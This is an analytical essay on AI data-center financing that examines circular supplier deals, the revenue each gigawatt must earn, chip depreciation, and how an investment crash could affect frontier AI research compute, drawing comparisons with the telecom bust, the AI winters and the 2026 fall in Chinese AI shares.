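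Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a larger deal that soon followed, for another set of chips for Anthropic, due from 2027. Broadcom again supports the safer part of the loan.

The method may become harder to repeat. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and the chips would cost about $700 billion at the first deal's price. If Broadcom guaranteed most of that, lenders would value each guarantee less, because several could fall due at once.

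### When suppliers fund their customers

Deals like these are often called circular because a supplier helps a customer buy the supplier's own products. Campbell and Pau, journalists at The Information, describe Broadcom's guarantee as a risky way to boost demand for its chips, and note that Broadcom has less money than Nvidia. Nvidia announced a similar plan in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centers full of Nvidia chips. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, which spends much of its money on their chips and data centers.

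Suppose a supplier spends $4 billion making chips and lends a customer the $10 billion to buy them. The supplier reports a profit of $6 billion. If the customer fails and the supplier can resell the chips for only $3 billion, it writes off $7 billion of the loan. Over the whole deal it has lost just $1 billion, because the money it lent came back as payment for the chips. But its investors had seen a $6 billion profit, and may have paid more for its shares or financed a new factory because of it.

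A guarantee has the same result. An outside lender lends the $10 billion, and the supplier pays $7 billion after the default. Because the supplier needs no cash at first, it can more easily support far more sales than it could finance itself.

Circular deals are fairly harmless when the customer's own customers pay enough to cover the bill, or when the supplier could easily sell the same chips to someone else. Carmakers lend to car buyers on this basis. They become dangerous when a customer can pay only with its supplier's money and the supplier treats those sales as proof that it should expand. The risk grows if the same few companies appear in many deals, because a single failure would then hit suppliers, landlords and lenders together.

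Anthropic now looks closer to the harmless case. Sacra's figures imply that it had about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against nearly $10 billion of compute costs and $1.7 billion of employee compensation. OpenAI depends more on investors. In August its revenue was running at a little over $40 billion a year, while it expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

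Circular deals can also make profits look better than they are. Amazon's net income of $21.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic. That gain came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, and Amazon couldn't spend it unless it sold shares.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

A bubble is more usefully defined as spending that expected revenue cannot repay. Anyone can check for this in advance by comparing costs with revenue forecasts, whereas people often call something a bubble only after prices have fallen.

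In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, $24 billion of it for servers and networking, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose the building and its equipment, which make up the other $14 billion, last 20 years and investors want a return of 8 percent a year, a little more than Lake Mariner's lenders charge. The revenue needed each year, in billions of dollars, is then:

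Revenue = 24 ÷ a(chip life) + 14 ÷ a(20) + 0.9

Here a(*n*) = (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.08, which is what a payment of $1 a year for *n* years is worth today.

| Chip life | Revenue needed to recover costs | Revenue needed for an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9.6 billion a year | $11.6 billion a year |
| 5 years | $6.4 billion a year | $8.3 billion a year |
| 6 years | $5.6 billion a year | $7.5 billion a year |

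This is the rent the owner needs. A lab that rents the whole gigawatt has to earn more, since it also pays staff. Anthropic's personnel costs were about a third of its compute costs in the first half of 2026. Adding a third brings the lab's required revenue to about $11 billion a year if chips last five years, and to nearly $16 billion if they last three.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts of capacity and $30 billion in annual revenue, or $9 billion per gigawatt. By August their annual revenue had reached $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If their capacity had grown at a rate of fourfold a year, they would have had about 8.3 gigawatts by then, or $12.6 billion per gigawatt. The true figure is probably higher, because newer chips need less power for the same work.

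The two labs therefore failed this test at the start of the year and passed it by August, provided chips last at least five years. The test is still rough, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Their combined total isn't strictly comparable with other revenue figures.

### How long chips keep earning

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. This yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces reported profit. Alphabet assumes that servers and networking equipment last six years. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argues that AI chips lose their value sooner and that hyperscalers are overstating their profits.

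The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment has a large effect on its reported profit. This equipment made up about 65 percent of Alphabet's investment in the third quarter of 2026. A year of buying at that rate would cost about $134 billion. Spreading that cost over six years would reduce profit by $22 billion a year, while spreading it over three would reduce profit by $45 billion a year. The difference is about 14 percent of Alphabet's current operating profit. The choice affects only when the cost reduces profit, since Alphabet has spent the same amount of cash either way.

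FactSet finds that the market has so far supported the longer chip lives. Rents and second-hand prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which came out three to six years ago, are holding up well, and rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026. But FactSet attributes this partly to a shortage of compute, and nobody has yet seen what a four-year-old AI chip earns when new ones are plentiful.

The return on a chip depends on how quickly its rent falls as well as how many years it lasts. Compute per dollar improves about 45 percent a year, so a competitor who waits a year can buy the same computing power for 31 percent less. In a market without shortages, rents for old chips should fall by roughly 31 percent a year. To earn an 8 percent return, the owner of a one-gigawatt data center would then need first-year revenue of $15.0 billion if chips last three years, $12.8 billion if they last five, and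 $12.4 billion if they last six. The last three years of a six-year life add little because the chip rents for so little by then. An owner who expects rents to fall this way therefore has to recover most of the cost early, however long the hardware keeps working.

Power shortages could also shorten chips' useful lives. OpenAI's planned New Mexico campus should get about three times as much computing per gigawatt as the company's data centers had in 2025. An owner who can't get more electricity may do better to replace working chips with more efficient ones.

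FactSet estimates that chips and other computing equipment will account for about 60 percent of capex in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022. More of the spending will therefore recur every few years, because a hyperscaler's data center soon becomes outdated if the company stops buying chips. A railway, by comparison, could keep running for a while even if its owner neglected the tracks.

### The revenue gap

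David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known case that AI spending has outrun revenue. In 2024, he doubled Nvidia's yearly sales to estimate the cost of whole data centers, then doubled the result because the companies using them need a gross margin of about 50%. He calculated that justifying the spending would take $600 billion a year in revenue, far more than companies were earning from AI.

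Applying Cahn's second step to the roughly $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026 gives $2 trillion. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter *Exponential View* that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year by August. That leaves a gap of about $1.8 trillion.

But Cahn's method requires one year's sales to pay for equipment that lasts several years. It also compares revenue from chips already running with spending on chips that haven't been switched on. The gigawatt calculation avoids both problems. If the chips last five years, each dollar invested has to bring in about 22 cents a year.

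| AI investment | Amount | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 (four largest spenders) | $340 billion | $75 billion |
| 2026 (worldwide) | $1 trillion | $220 billion |
| 2027 (worldwide, from Goldman's forecast) | $1.4 trillion | $310 billion |
| Total by 2028 | $2.7 trillion | about $600 billion |

AI revenue would have to triple in about two years to repay this spending, which means growing roughly 75 percent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing far faster than that. Their combined revenue nearly doubled in about three months at the start of the year and doubled again in about four, so growth may already be slowing a little.

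The $600 billion is probably too low, because it leaves out the labs' staff costs and what smaller investors spent before 2026. If chips lasted three years, it would be more than $800 billion. But the $200 billion leaves out what companies gain from AI without selling it, such as Meta's extra advertising revenue.

By this test, the spending up to 2026 doesn't look like a bubble. The case for 2027 is weaker because it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Another doubling of capex would meet the test only if revenue doubled too.

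Cahn later argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only AGI could justify the 100 to 250 gigawatts of data centers that companies were then discussing. If each gigawatt needs $8.3 billion in annual revenue, 100 gigawatts would need $830 billion, about four times current AI revenue, and 250 would need $2.1 trillion. The first figure seems reachable with better versions of existing products, but the second is close to 2 percent of the world economy and does seem to require AI that replaces a lot of labor. AI progress has sped up since Cahn wrote that it had tapered off.

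A second worry is that too much depends on two customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from nearly all the hyperscalers, and S&P cited this kind of concentration when it downgraded Oracle. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, largely to supply OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Oracle would still owe the rent and have to find other tenants for several gigawatts of capacity.

Those customers' profits are also short-lived. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much OpenAI earned in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross margin of roughly 30 percent, compared with about 40 percent at Anthropic. Staff, marketing and administration used up the rest. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the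 release, so GPT-5 didn't repay its development costs before a newer model replaced it.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered all of its compute costs, including research. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-5 estimate, but it comes from only one lab, and the revenue may not keep covering those costs if competition forces prices down.

Strong demand is the best argument against the view that the build-out is a bubble. 王 reports that third-quarter revenue rose 39 percent at Amazon's cloud division, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, though some of Google's growth came from selling chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy has an interest in saying so, but the chip shortage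 and higher rents also suggest strong demand.

Amazon's accounts give a rough idea of the return. Its cloud division spent $96.5 billion on capital projects in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the division's operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $26 billion a year, which would be a 27 percent return on the 2025 spending. If 60 percent of that spending went to servers, and they lasted three years instead of six, the return would be about 17 percent. Some of the extra profit came from newer capacity and from ordinary cloud computing, so the return on AI chips alone could be lower. Much of the demand comes from labs that are spending investors' money.

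### Shares, data centers and progress

Most official warnings have been about share prices. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and the shares of AI companies looked particularly expensive. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared the boom with the internet bubble of the late 1990s. In January 2026 it estimated that even a moderate fall in AI shares could reduce world economic growth by 0.4 percentage points.

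In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was less worried about the damage spreading to banks because companies weren't relying on debt to pay for the boom. Hyperscalers have since borrowed heavily, so that reassurance is out of date. In December 2025, the Bank of England was already highlighting AI companies' growing links with credit markets.

Shares can be too expensive even if every data center is profitable. If investors who have been paying 40 times a company's yearly profit decide to pay only 25 times, the share price falls by 37.5 percent, even if profit stays the same and every chip is in use. Alphabet's shares lost about 12 percent in a day in October 2026, just after it reported that cloud revenue had doubled. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that investors were worried about slower growth in search advertising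 and about who would pay for the build-out. The next day, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Neither fall is strong evidence of whether customers want more compute.

Hyperscalers' shares weren't an obvious bubble in the year to July 2026. FactSet found that most of the five companies had underperformed the S&P 500 over that period. Investors had moved their money to the hyperscalers' suppliers, especially makers of memory chips. If shares are overpriced, the worst cases may be among suppliers whose profits depend on the shortage continuing.

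The technology can also advance while data centers lose money. If several labs have equally good models, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit and investors get very little. Better algorithms could reduce investors' returns too, by making old chips less valuable. Conversely, data centers could make money in a decade of slow progress. You and Bye expect AI revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because many people and companies have yet to adopt what already exists.

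Share prices matter more for AI progress than they did in 2024, when hyperscalers could pay for nearly everything themselves. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter of 2026. At a price 12 percent lower, the same shares would have raised about $1.5 billion less, a small loss for Alphabet. But a company with Oracle's credit rating, or a lab that has yet to make a profit, could be unable to raise the money at all.

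## What an investment crash would do to progress

A crash would hurt AI research most if labs could no longer raise money and had to rely on revenue from customers. In a milder crash, share prices could fall while companies keep building data centers, or companies could stop increasing their spending while labs continue to use the chips they have. These crashes would have very different effects on research compute, though news reports might call any of them the end of the AI boom.

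### From share prices to research budgets

The last big fall in technology shares hardly affected AI. In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite index lost about a third of its value, and Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds. The four biggest spenders kept their capex roughly flat the next year, yet sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold, partly because companies moved money into AI from other projects. AI was a small part of their budgets then but now takes about three-quarters, so a company that wants to protect its AI spending has much less to cut elsewhere.

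A fall in share prices can also raise a lab's costs, because labs pay their staff partly in stock. If the stock loses half its value, the lab has to grant twice as many shares or pay in cash that it could have spent on renting chips.

If the markets for shares, bonds and private loans all closed to AI companies at once, the four biggest spenders could keep building at about the same pace. At their third-quarter rate, they collect about $700 billion a year from their operations, which is close to their planned capital spending for 2026. They would have to stop paying dividends, though, and they could lose some of that income, because it comes from labs that are spending investors' money. Oracle, whose capital spending far exceeds its cash flow, would have to cut back. Still, a financing freeze alone would be more likely to stop construction from growing than to stop it altogether.

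Some labs could cope with a crash better than others. Anthropic already earns more than it spends on compute and staff, so it could keep up its research without investors as long as its customers kept paying. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its August level, it would have to cut about $10 billion from the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026, not counting staff costs. If half its compute goes to research and the whole cut came from research, its research compute would fall by about 40 percent.

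### Why the stock of chips keeps growing

When companies stop increasing their purchases, they still add to the chips already running. Say yearly additions of compute have long grown 2.5-fold, about the recent rate, and count the latest year's addition as 1. The year before added 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on, so the whole stock is:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

Adding 1 again the next year makes the stock 60 percent larger. The table assumes nobody retires any chips. The second column gives the first-year change in spending if a dollar buys 45 percent more compute than the year before.

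| Yearly additions of compute | Change in spending, year 1 | Stock growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold | +72% | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| Grow 1.45-fold (flat spending) | 0 | 87% | 67% | 58% |
| Stay flat | −31% | 60% | 38% | 27% |
| Halve, then stay flat | −66% | 30% | 23% | 19% |

If companies cut their spending by two-thirds, the world's AI compute would still grow 30 percent in a year, but that would be a drastic slowdown. If a lab's compute grew at that rate, the formula that links compute to time horizons implies that horizons would grow about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold.

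Ignoring chip retirement makes little difference at first, because 84 percent of the stock is less than two years old, but it matters more later. If chips last five years and additions stay flat, the stock stops growing in the fifth year, when new chips only replace the large batch bought just before the crash. If additions halve instead, the stock shrinks by a sixth that year.

The slowdown would also start late, since companies can't easily cancel chips they have ordered or abandon half-finished buildings.

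### The case for a slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov predicts a slowdown even without a crash. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, mainly because developers more than doubled their spending per system each year. At that pace, a system that cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov considers unaffordable without far more capable AI. If spending per system stops rising, computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year, so Nesov expects a repeat of this decade's growth to take until about 2050.

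A commenter on the essay expects competition to eliminate most of Nvidia's profit margin, which would cut the cost of a data center by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that even the larger saving would shorten the wait by less than three years. The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its old rate. Labs no longer rushing to absorb new chips and staff could learn to make better use of the ones they have.

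Bengio and colleagues describe a more abrupt version. They warn that companies may sharply cut spending on scaling if AI investments don't produce enough revenue. Growth in training compute, which they put at fivefold a year, would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms, which come partly from experiments. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the most pessimistic, AI stops improving soon after 2025, and a large drop in investment is one of several possible causes.

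Research is also the easiest thing for a lab to cut. Canceling experiments may not hurt a lab until its next model falls behind, whereas it loses revenue immediately if it stops serving customers. The same chips can often be used for research or for serving customers, so a lab with unmet demand could shift compute from research to customers within weeks or months and start making a profit. Anthropic could shift a lot, since it uses most of its compute for research.

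*Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, argues that when a recession or a long fall in share prices makes investors impatient, labs will have to move people and money from AI research to products such as customer-service agents. According to the essay, investors would especially dislike efforts to build an automated AI researcher, because these pay off only if they lead to AGI.

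The essay predicted this shift within 12 to 18 months, and it hadn't happened by late 2026. Investors hadn't lost patience either, so the essay's main claim remains untested. But its distinction between products and research seems too sharp, because customers pay for coding agents that also speed up the labs' own research.

### The case for an overhang

A crash would leave behind millions of chips. If their owners went bankrupt, buyers could get the chips for a fraction of the original price and rent them out cheaply. The chips could then form a compute overhang, a stock of computing power large enough for AI capability to rise quickly once better methods or new funding arrive.

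The surviving labs might then gain more from cheap chips than they lost from slower construction. The table uses the earlier estimates for the five best-supplied labs to show how their research compute would change in a year if additions halved and the world's stock grew 30 percent.

| What happens to existing chips | Labs' share of world compute | Part used for research | Change in research compute |
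|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 38% | 60% | 1.3-fold |
| Labs turn research chips over to customers | 38% | 30% | 0.65-fold |
| Labs take over other users' chips | 60% | 60% | 2.1-fold |
| Labs do both | 60% | 30% | About the same |

The same collapse in building could therefore cut research compute by a third or double it. The doubling could happen only once, and it would require other users to give up chips, which failing startups would do but Google and Meta probably wouldn't. The labs themselves might also fail.

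Scarcity could also push researchers toward efficiency. Chinese companies have had limited access to advanced chips for years. 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) reports that Tencent's managers told investors in November 2026 that Chinese-made chips now process far more tokens than the managers had imagined a year earlier. But algorithms were already improving about threefold a year during the boom, so it's unclear how much faster they would improve if money were scarce.

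Cheap chips still need electricity and maintenance, which cost about $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt. If the newest chips rent for $8.3 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to give the owner an 8 percent return, their rent could fall by 89 percent before it no longer covered those running costs. Chips like those OpenAI used in 2025 do about a third as much computing with the same power, so their owners would do better to switch them off once rents had fallen by about 65 percent.

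Some chips might sit idle for other reasons. Lenders who repossess them may need months to find a buyer, and a cloud company might hold back capacity to stop prices from falling further.

### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. When lenders lost confidence, US telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million.

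Internet use kept growing through the bust. In *Internet traffic growth* (2003), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic was still close to doubling every year. The network had plenty of room for it, since by some 2001 estimates about 3 percent of US fiber was in use. Later internet companies, including Google, bought unused fiber cheaply.

Telecom research did much worse than telecom use after the industry's crash. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, went from about 153,000 employees in 1999 to about 35,000 in 2003, though some of those jobs moved to companies it spun off. An AI crash could similarly leave people using more AI every year while fewer researchers work on improving it.

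Chips left over from a crash would be less useful than leftover fiber. Cable can last for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips can't be upgraded this way, and after three years of 45 percent yearly gains, a dollar spent on new chips buys three times as much computing. Most fiber had also never carried any traffic, while AI chips were in short supply in late 2026, so a crash would free up chips only to the extent that customers stopped using them.

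The buildings and power connections are more like fiber because they can outlast several generations of chips. A company that bought an empty site after a crash could skip the wait for permits and a grid connection, then fill the site with newer chips when funding returned.

### Earlier collapses in AI funding

AI research has lost its funding twice before, in periods now called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain then ended support for AI research at most of its universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA became more demanding and reportedly canceled a $3 million-a-year speech-recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University.

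The second collapse followed a commercial boom. Companies had bought expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, and often ran them on expensive computers called Lisp machines. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 after ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending again. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million, an amount the AI industry now invests every three and a half hours.

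Some of the most important ideas in modern AI come from the years around the second collapse. Researchers popularized backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, in 1986. LeCun's group used it to read handwritten digits in 1989, and the LSTM followed in 1997. But neural networks became the field's dominant approach only after 2012, when researchers trained them on chips designed for video games. The ideas survived with little funding, but computers took many years to become powerful enough for them to work well.

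That computing power arrived because people bought PCs and game consoles, regardless of what happened to AI. Today AI companies are almost the only buyers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Unlike the earlier collapses, a crash would therefore remove much of the funding for better chips. Nesov's 1.4-fold yearly improvement might then be too optimistic.

### The fall in Chinese AI shares

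Chinese AI shares fell sharply in 2026. By late October, the Star50 index of mainland technology companies had lost 40 percent in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (AsiaOne, 2026). Investors were worried about demand for AI and restrictions on Chinese exports. The chipmakers Hygon and Cambricon fell more than 40 percent from their July highs, although *Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reports that their revenue rose 58 and 107 percent, respectively, in the first nine months of the year.

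Spending hardly reacted. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) on capital projects between July and September. Tencent spent more than six times as much as a year earlier, and it expects cash payments for capital projects to stay near their peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). It also raised research and development spending by 42 percent, even though its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Prepayments for computing power account for the whole shortfall.

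Alibaba's capital spending was 60 percent higher than a year earlier but a quarter lower than in the previous three months, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The company may also lower its long-term targets for computing power. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, attributed this to changing government policies on computing power, not a lack of money. Alibaba had raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) for AI by selling shares in August, after the fall had begun.

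Private investors were also still interested. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, above its target of $1 billion to $2 billion (*China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026). In August it was reportedly seeking more at a $50 billion valuation (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*, 2026).

The labs didn't visibly slow down. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Tencent released its Hy4 model in November, according to its third-quarter results. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that its next model might take longer, but he attributed the possible delay to limits on advanced chips.

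These releases are weak evidence that a crash wouldn't matter. The labs had paid for much of the work before shares fell, so any harm would probably show up in 2027 or later. Share prices in China have also fallen so far without a general loss of funding. Smaller listed labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai are more exposed than Tencent because they have no large business that could pay for research if investors stopped funding it.

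### Who would step in

Keeping frontier research going would cost much less than continuing the whole build-out. OpenAI and Anthropic probably spend about $40 billion a year on research compute. Microsoft's free cash flow in the third quarter was running at an annual rate of nearly twice that, so it could pay for all of that research. For Amazon and Google, buying a struggling Anthropic might cost less than losing it as a customer.

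A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* expects frontier research to survive a crash mainly inside profitable technology companies or with government support. That could reduce the number of competing labs, and the new owners might prefer research that helps their existing products. The commenter also thinks the resulting pause in the race could give supporters of an international agreement to slow AI another chance.

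Governments can afford to help, since the research compute of both labs would cost less than a tenth of the US defense budget. Neither the United States nor China would want to stop while the other continued. But governments led the cuts to AI funding in the 1970s, and rescuing AI companies could be unpopular with voters who are already rejecting data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout because other companies would replace any developer that failed. Governments are therefore more likely to support military or scientific projects than to rescue investors.

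### Would a crash be evidence about AI?

A crash could also change forecasts by providing evidence about whether AI progress is stalling. A forecaster who would become more pessimistic about AI after a crash should become more optimistic if the boom continues. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that progress is about to stall, and that a crash within two years is 60 percent likely if it does and 30 percent likely if it doesn't. A crash should then raise the forecaster's estimate of a stall to about 46 percent, and two years without one should lower it to about 20 percent.

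The cause of a crash matters more than its size. A rise in interest rates could bring down AI shares whether or not models were improving, so a crash of that kind should barely change forecasts of AI progress. Some falls result from progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a sell-off in technology shares in July because it came close to the best American models. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Z.ai shares dropped sharply in October after Moonshot showed its next model.

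After a crash, paid use would be a better guide to future progress than share prices. If the price of computing fell and customers bought much more of it, the crash would probably mean that investors had overpaid for a useful technology, as they did with fiber. If customers bought less even at lower prices, the models would be less useful to them than investors had hoped, and there would be more reason to lower forecasts of fast progress.
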